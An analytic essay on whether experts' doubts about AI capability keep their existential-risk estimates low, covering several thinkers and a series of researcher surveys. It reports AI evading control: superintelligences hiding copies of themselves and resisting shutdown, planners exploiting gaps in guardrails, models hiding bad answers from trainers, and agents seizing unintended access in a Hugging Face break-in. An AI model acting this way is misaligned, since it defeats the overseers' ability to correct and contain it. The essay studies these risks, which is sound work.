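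Two of the seven thought safety research should concentrate on LLMs regardless of how capable LLMs become, because nobody can run experiments on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

Adam Gleave, one of the doubters, thought developers might run out of training data first. Daniel Filan, another doubter, recalled that people had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He suspected they were now making the same mistake about LLMs. He compared a human-level LLM to an unlimited supply of new graduates, and argued that Google could not run on new graduates alone because it would run out of people to supervise them.

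Neither man concluded that AI was safe. Gleave said that an AI no smarter than himself could be a serious danger if it could make a thousand copies of itself that worked without rest. Filan thought the most likely disaster was an economy that AIs run for themselves, with humans confined to something like a wildlife reserve in Australia. People wouldn't have to die in that scenario, but humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

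Belrose, by contrast, thought deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was here to stay, but gave AI only about a 1% chance of taking over. Seven of the 17 interviewees found the standard takeover story at least partly convincing, and two explicitly rejected it. Some doubted LLMs and still feared AI, but safety researchers are a self-selected group, so these interviews can't show how the two kinds of doubt correlate among experts in general.

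### Objections that would survive AGI

Popular arguments against worrying about existential risk often include no claims about how LLMs work. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three that they considered especially common in the media, none of which has a premise about pattern matching. They concluded that all three contain useful points but don't justify giving existential risk less attention.

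According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Proponents say it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and focuses politicians on future AI. Swoboda and colleagues find these claims largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear of extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, which suggests that concern about future AI had not distracted him from present harms.

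Even if the Distraction Argument were sound, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction, not to think extinction less likely. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% could accept it. Marcus's "own goal" complaint is similar and has a similar weakness, since companies might have raised their billions without help from people who fear AI.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI threatens humanity only through people's carelessness, malice or gullibility. Since society should correct these failings anyway, defenders of the argument see little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers who each act sensibly might still create a danger together. If defenders count that as frailty too, then every technological disaster involves frailty and the claim is uninformative. People may also need to study takeovers to learn which failings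 matter most.

This argument is the closest of the three to capability scepticism, because its supporters often say that today's AI is dangerous only to people who overestimate it. But someone could make the same argument about a highly capable AI, by saying that giving it control of an army would be foolish.

According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, even if superintelligence is possible and could have harmful goals, people would still have several chances to stop a disaster. They could refuse to build the machine, keep control of its electricity and chips, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the chances after a superintelligence exists are poor, since it could hack into systems, persuade people to help it and hide copies of itself. They find refusing to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate.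 None of the leading companies joined the pause that the 2023 letter requested.

Their answer about the later checkpoints depends heavily on their definition of superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds people's at virtually everything, including persuasion and planning. People might well be able to switch off an AI that was only as capable as a good engineer. So the argument is stronger than they acknowledge when applied to the first AGI, and much weaker when applied to later systems. Risto Uuk, one of the researchers, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, though readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

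### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more developed account of how people could stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The comparison implies that AI matters a great deal. Electricity changed almost everything, but factories took decades to benefit because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses and public services to adopt AI about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

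"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes what a system can do (its capability) from how much it can change its environment (its power). A model might be able to run a power station without having access to one. The paper argues that people can let capability grow while controlling how much power AI gets, and that more and more human work will consist of this control. Many of the methods already exist. Engineers give each program only the access it needs, exchanges halt trading automatically when prices swing too fast, and auditors check records afterwards.

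The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a problem for this view, because OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. Limiting the power people give to AI is not enough if a capable system can take power for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Newport is right to blame poor containment, and that better containment is ordinary engineering. But competition could still prevent companies from doing that engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor think markets and regulators often punish unsafe products, and point to self-driving cars, where the more cautious companies have done better. This argument is persuasive for products that fail in public, but less so for a model that a company uses secretly to gain an advantage over its rivals.

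In September 2025 they clarified that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. In November they and three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology.

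That concession makes Narayanan and Kapoor harder to classify. Their distinction between capability and power could reassure someone who expects AGI next year, but Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured partly because they expect change to be slow. Evidence of very fast progress would therefore count against their view of the risk, though less directly than for someone who relied only on the weakness of LLMs.

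### Belrose and Pope on why AI might be easy to control

Belrose and Pope, two machine-learning researchers, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1% in *AI Is Easy to Control* (November 2023). They based their optimism on how developers train neural networks. They pointed out that parents and teachers can influence a child only from outside, while a developer can adjust every connection in a network. Training does this automatically, changing each connection in whichever direction improves the model's answers. Developers can also replay the same situation thousands of times with small variations, which nobody can do with a child.

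They also thought human values would be easy for AI to learn, because moral judgements appear throughout human writing and LLMs pick them up well before becoming capable enough to be dangerous. They saw even "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to break its rules, as a sign of control, because the model obeys the user when it should have obeyed the developer.

Developers can adjust every connection in a model without knowing which adjustments would make it honest. Interpretability researchers can still explain only some of a model's inner workings, and training that rewards answers that look good may also reward a model for hiding bad ones. Belrose and Pope would reply that training doesn't require anyone to understand the connections, just as most people evolved to care about their children without anyone understanding brains. It is an open question whether training will still work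 when a model is better than its trainers at predicting what they will reward.

In December 2023, Byrnes asked whether everyone could agree to disregard Belrose and Pope's essay if powerful AI turned out to need a very different kind of training from LLMs. If so, the essay offers little reassurance to a capability sceptic who expects AGI to come from some other method. Here confidence in LLMs supports doubt about the risk, the opposite of what we would expect from the pattern-matching argument.

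Belrose's 1% covers only a takeover by AI. In the 2024 interviews, Belrose also gave about a 5% chance that AI would make wealth and power so unequal, and so permanently, that the outcome ruined humanity's prospects or was worse than death. Together the two figures come to about 6%, twice Marcus's 3% for extinction, though Marcus might also have a higher total if asked about permanent tyranny. But a reader who knew only their reputations would probably guess that Marcus, the famous critic of AI hype, was less worried than Belrose about takeover, and that Belrose was less worried than Marcus about everything else.

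### Schmidhuber on machines that lose interest in us

Schmidhuber, whose work on neural networks in the 1990s helped make modern AI possible, has for decades expected machines to surpass people. In an interview with *The Guardian* in May 2023, he said that the rise of AI was inevitable but people should not fear it. He argued that most AI research aims to make lives longer, healthier and easier, and that people can use the same tools to defend themselves against those who misuse them. He expects superintelligent machines to set their own goals and to be more interested in one another than in humans.

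Since at least the 2010s he has also argued that such machines would leave Earth, because most of the resources they might want are in space. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Machines that could collect the rest would have little to gain from fighting people over our share.

But machines that are indifferent to people could still harm them, as builders harm ants by paving over a nest. The machines would also start on Earth, and might use up the nearest resources before they could reach any others. Schmidhuber suggests that curious machines would want to study life, and so would have a reason to preserve it. Scientists' curiosity has sometimes harmed laboratory animals, though, and curiosity ends once there is nothing left to learn. Of this group's arguments for calm, his makes the largest claims about a superintelligence's motives and has the least evidence.

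### Why LeCun doesn't fit the table

LeCun doubts the capabilities of LLMs but not of machines in general, so his place in a table of "doubts capability" against "doubts risk" depends on which kind of AI is meant. His views on capability and risk also depend on each other in an unexpected way.

In talks in 2023 he gave a simple argument for why LLMs can't be reliable. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the answer never recovers, the chance that n tokens are all right is

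P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that nobody could fully control such a system. His argument is weak because it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Models that check their work can correct mistakes, and they now produce long proofs that a computer has verified.

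His alternative, described in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), would predict the results of its possible actions and choose the ones with the lowest cost. Put simply, it would look for the action a that minimises

C(task, a) + C(guardrails, a)

The first cost measures how far the machine is from finishing its task, and the second measures how badly the predicted result breaks the designers' rules. LeCun thinks such a machine would be safe because it would check every plan against those rules before acting. He has also long denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have this wish because they evolved as social animals, and that machines need not have it.

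Russell objected in a public exchange that year that even a machine with no urge to survive, whose only task was to fetch coffee, would have a reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that people would correct mistakes as they went along. He has since compared this to how engineers made jet engines safe by testing and refining them.

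The comparison is incomplete in an important way, because a jet engine doesn't search for ways around its safety features. Suppose that one plan in a million completes the task by exploiting a gap in the guardrails. A weak planner that examines 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. A strong one that examines ten million will almost certainly find one, and may well choose it. So if the guardrails work on early, weak versions, that would be poor evidence that they will work on later ones. LeCun could be right that designers will find the gaps first, but they would have to keep doing so as the planners get stronger.

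LeCun's doubt that LLMs will become AGI is one of his main reasons for being calm about existential risk. His confidence about safety applies to the kind of AI he wants to build, not to LLMs. If LLMs did become AGI, then by his own account nobody could fully control them.

### The positions compared

The table gives dates because views of AI's abilities go out of date quickly and some experts have changed their minds.

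| Person and date | Current methods | Eventual AGI | Risk | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2023–2026 | LLMs are an off-ramp | Yes, but not soon | Catastrophe is a serious danger; extinction about 3% (July 2025) | Weak AI can have great power, and later AI may be harder to control |
| Russell, 2019–2023 | Probably not enough in 2023; has also given AGI one to four years | Yes | High unless designers change how they set objectives | A capable machine with the wrong objective will resist correction |
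| Byrnes, 2022–2025 | LLMs will not reach superintelligence | Yes, by a brain-like method | Very high | Nobody knows how to program the drives that make people kind |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Useful, with slow adoption | Possible, but not a normal technology if it came soon | Low enough for ordinary safeguards and resilience | People can limit AI's power even as its capability grows |
| Belrose and Pope, 2023–2024 | Deep learning will probably continue to work | Yes | Takeover about 1%; Belrose adds about 5% for permanent inequality | Developers can adjust the whole network, and models learn human values early |
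| Schmidhuber, 2023 | Neural networks are the right basis | Yes, far beyond human level | Low | Superintelligent machines will have better things to do elsewhere |
| LeCun, 2019–2026 | LLMs are a dead end | Yes, by a method that predicts and plans | None that worries him | Designers can build guardrails into the machine's objective |

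## When AI improves, do sceptics change their view of the risk?

If doubt about AI's capabilities keeps experts' p(doom) low, their estimates should rise as AI improves and the doubt fades. An expert who has given up the doubt but still offers the same low figure must have another reason for it. Following people over time is therefore a better test than a single survey. Suppose that a person's stated risk is

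R = A + bC

A single survey compares experts who differ in temperament, profession and other traits that affect their estimates of the risk. Those estimates could therefore be correlated with confidence that AI will be highly capable even if that confidence has no effect on them. If the same expert answers twice and the other traits stay the same, dividing the change in their risk estimate by the change in their confidence gives the size of the effect.

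Comparing an expert's p(doom) before and after AI improves shows the effect of the improvement only if nothing else changed in the meantime. In the summer of 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face. If an expert's p(doom) has risen since the spring, either could be the reason.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers largely the same questions four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence alongside their answers to the general question about extinction.

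| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | Years away | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over those 14 months, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 12 years earlier (13 by the count of Grace and colleagues), while the median estimate of existential risk stayed at 5%. This seems to count against the idea that doubt about AI's capabilities keeps risk estimates low.

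But the general question has no deadline, and moving the date from 2059 to 2047 barely affects a long-run risk. Even a limit of 100 years would hardly help. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 50% date n years away implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(t/n) that the machines arrive within t years:

| Survey | Chance of arrival within 10 years | Chance of arrival within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
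| 2022 | 17% | 85% |
| 2023 | 25% | 94% |
| 2024 | 32% | 98% |

If the machines are equally dangerous whenever they arrive, a 100-year risk of 5% in 2022 should have risen to only 5.6% in 2023 and 5.8% in 2024. A respondent who rounds to the nearest 5% would have written 5% each time. The ten-year risk should have nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, so a question about the next decade would have been a far better test.

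Researchers' forecasts for the automation of every occupation imply a larger effect. They gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2164 in the 2022 survey, by 2116 in 2023 and by 2098 in 2024. On the same assumptions, a 100-year risk of 5% in 2022 would have risen to 6.8% in 2023 and 7.9% in 2024. Earlier dates could therefore explain only part of the increase to 10%. Some researchers may have decided that AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner, because people will have less time to prepare, or they may have become more worried for reasons unrelated to dates.

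The medians also overstate the increase. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, then jump to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. About 40% did so in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3% for the general question, and from 16.6% to 18.2% for all three wordings combined. The combined increase is about 2.2 standard errors, assuming that the 2024 answers were as widely spread as those Kauk reports for 2023, so researchers probably did become slightly more worried.

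### What separate samples can show

AI Impacts surveyed different people each time, so its results can show that opinion in the field has shifted but not that anyone changed their mind. Suppose newcomers made up 40% of the 2024 sample and their estimates averaged 20.7%, while everyone else's still averaged 16.6%. The overall mean would be 18.2%, as observed, even though nobody had revised their estimate.

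Another problem with comparing 2022 and 2023 is that AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey covered six venues. Only about 150 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, so that year's median was also less certain. The 2023 and 2024 surveys are easier to compare because they used the same six venues, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

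The averages also don't show whether the researchers who moved their forecasts earlier are the ones who became more worried. The 2023 answers are public, so anyone could check whether people who expected the machines sooner also gave higher estimates of the risk. That would be another correlation at a single point in time, but from a much larger sample than Field's.

Capable AI may also raise people's hopes. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases has some reason to welcome its earlier arrival, even if that makes a disaster more likely in the next decade.

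Views on the pace of development were similarly mixed in December 2024. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys don't establish a trend, because their questions differ. People can also want a slower pace to protect jobs or security without having a high p(doom).

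### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to the right design, because the same experts and superforecasters answer its surveys repeatedly. In 2025 the panellists predicted that 28% of the panel would judge progress by 2030 to be "slow" and 23% would judge it "rapid". In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

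Superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, but they were less worried about it. In May and June 2026 the institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 2.4% among superforecasters, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. As in the institute's earlier study of 22 people, doubt about whether powerful AI will arrive can't explain the gap.

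Superforecasters also thought AI was likely to do serious damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, compared with 62% for the median expert. They seem to doubt mainly that AI would kill a tenth of humanity. One of the panel's more optimistic members wrote that the most plausible ways for so many people to die probably involved human decisions, even if AI played a secondary role.

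We can compare these answers with those from the institute's 2022 tournament, which used the same definition of catastrophe. The median superforecaster's estimate was 2.13% in 2022 and 2.4% in 2026, although AI had improved enormously in between. The median AI expert's estimate fell from 12% to 5%. The groups contained different people and the institute recruited the experts differently, so the experts' fall may reflect recruitment more than changing opinions. But if AI progress alone strongly affected estimates of the risk, we would expect some sign of it among the superforecasters.

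The panel's conditional forecasts suggest the opposite. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
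|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The experts treated capability as a reason for concern, especially in the short term. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a catastrophe.

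On these figures, an expert who gives the rapid world a 20% chance and the slow world 80% should put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%. If AI's progress leads the expert to reverse those odds, the estimate should rise to 8.4%. Many experts may need to shift their odds in this direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. If so, and if the experts are right about how dangerous each world would be, their overall estimate of the risk is too low.

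Sceptics who say that rapid AI progress would make them raise their estimate of the risk may not raise it if that progress happens. They may decide that the progress was less rapid than it looked, or that people are coping with it well. The panel first repeated one of its 2025 questions in spring 2026, but that question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, not about catastrophe.

### Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio

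Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was a prominent capability sceptic. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he wrote that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel. It answered 18 hours and 33 minutes, and Hofstadter concluded that the model was clueless. A year later, he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had long thought that machines that could rival people were too far off to worry about, but successive advances in chess, Go, translation and then LLMs had changed his mind. He now feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity.

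He spoke of humans being eclipsed, which need not mean extinction, and he gave no p(doom). He was frightened by how fast models were improving but still unimpressed by their prose. That July in *The Atlantic*, he complained that a GPT-4 essay imitating his voice was nothing like him.

Geoffrey Hinton's doubt was only about timing, since he never thought neural networks were a dead end. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had once thought AI was 30 to 50 years or more from surpassing people, but no longer did. He was impressed that an LLM could hold far more knowledge than any person in far fewer connections. He also noted that thousands of copies of a model can share what each has learned, which people can't do. If he is right, digital minds would keep their advantage over ours even if progress slowed.

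In late 2024 Hinton put the risk at 10% to 20% over the next 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 3% to 7% per decade. According to Prospect, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". That is weaker than making the estimate himself, but it suggests that his own estimate has risen or that he now expects the danger sooner.

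Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also changed his mind after ChatGPT. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and in 2023 he revised this to between 5 and 20 years. He had known the arguments about existential risk for some time, but wrote that year that he had found it hard to take them seriously, partly because nobody likes to think their life's work could be harmful. The arguments had not improved much by 2023, but he now believed they would apply much sooner.

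Of the three Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio came to expect human-level AI much sooner and grew alarmed, while LeCun kept his doubts about LLMs and stayed calm. This is what we would expect if doubt about capabilities keeps p(doom) low, although LeCun's calm may also reflect his trust that designers will build in guardrails. Famous converts are also a biased sample, because newspapers report it when an AI pioneer becomes frightened of AI, but not when an equally distinguished researcher is amazed by ChatGPT and remains unworried.

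### People who accept the capability and remain calm

Some people accept that AI may be very capable and still doubt that it poses an existential risk. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist, according to Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He still considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, and says people believe in it mainly because of science fiction.

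The comparison with aliens isn't convincing, because nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build aliens. Stories about a danger also don't make it less likely. But Kaplan's view is a good example of scepticism about risk that has not changed as AI has improved. Telling him that models are now much better at mathematics would not change his mind, because he already thinks they are very good.

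In his 2026 essay *2023*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes changing his mind only about AI's capabilities. In an earlier job, he and his colleagues had tried to use GPT-2 for simple classification tasks in policy research, and it failed. By 2023, LLMs could do those tasks easily, and he realised that "real AI" might be on the horizon. Yet he wrote the essay to explain why he is not a doomer. He also says recent US government actions against the AI industry confirmed many of the fears he first considered seriously in 2023. For him, more powerful AI raised the stakes of a conflict between the state and private companies.

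### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued partly about whether a sceptic who misjudged AI's abilities should change his mind about its risk. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and instead set out his reasons in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. Alexander replied with his own letter.

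Alexander lists three occasions on which he thinks Pinker underestimated LLMs. The first was in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The second was in 2022, when LLMs could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. The third was in 2023, when Pinker pointed out that models still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Whether it has depends on the measure, but few people would now defend the spirit of his prediction.

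Alexander accepts that progress will level off at some point, but argues that sceptics have given no compelling reason why it should do so just below human ability. He also rejects Pinker's claim that intelligence is too varied to extrapolate. He suggests that the same logic would let us deny that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, because things can be big in some ways and small in others. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and he cites a study in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

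The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that one factor lies behind all of AI's skills. Developers usually give a larger model more data of every kind, so its skills would improve together even if they were separate. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on such a factor. If AI keeps improving at everything, it will eventually surpass people even at the tasks it does worst.

According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese account of the letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable LLMs would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. But he still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction. He thinks stories such as the one about an AI that kills everyone to make more paperclips rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously,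 and thinks careful engineering, independent oversight and human control will do more to address them than talk of doom.

Pinker's calm doesn't seem to have depended mainly on doubting LLMs, so his concession matters less than it otherwise would. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that the pessimists build long chains of abstract reasoning on dubious assumptions, and that their discussions are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology and the history of technology. An AI's ability to prove theorems would not refute these objections.

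Still, the concession should raise Pinker's estimate of the risk somewhat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2019 he gave highly capable AI a 10% chance of arriving this century and, because he doubts that it would try to dominate, only a 2% chance of causing extinction if it did arrive. His p(doom) from that source would have been 0.2%. If he now gives its arrival a 60% chance and keeps the 2%, his p(doom) should be 1.2%, which is six times as high but still far below Alexander's 20%. He could therefore accept all of Alexander's points about capability and remain a risk sceptic by most people's standards.

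Alexander could also argue that someone who has repeatedly misjudged what AI can do should be less confident about what it will do next, including what goals it will have. This seems fair, but the same rule applies to pessimists, some of whom expected AI systems to interpret instructions too literally. Both records are reasons for less certainty, and for someone who puts the risk close to zero, less certainty generally means a higher estimate.

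Pinker can also fall back on an argument that better models alone can't refute. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, he and the writer Richard Hanania discuss whether intelligence has diminishing returns. If it does, an AI much cleverer than people might be only slightly better at getting its way, because overcoming many obstacles takes time, money or experiments rather than thought. Testing this would require seeing what capable AI systems achieve when people or rivals resist them, which benchmarks don't measure.

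### Experiments on capability and perceived risk

A clean experiment would vary only what people learn about AI's abilities. The closest experiments changed something else.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, without making them less concerned about present harms. This shows that people respond to being told that AI is dangerous, but the experiments didn't test what people conclude about the danger when they are shown that AI is capable. The public also knows less about AI than experts do, so headlines can change the public's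 views more easily.

Field's reading experiment and Soares's Harvard event also exposed people to claims about danger. None of these experiments isolated the effect of capability, and only Field's was designed for experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by building on forecasts it has already collected. Its panellists have estimated how dangerous AI would be if progress were slow and if it were rapid. If the institute asks them each year how fast they think progress has been and how high the risk now is, it can compare each person's new estimate with their earlier one for that rate of progress. Suppose a panellist gave 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. If they later concede that progress was rapid but still answer 2%, they would have to explain what else had changed.
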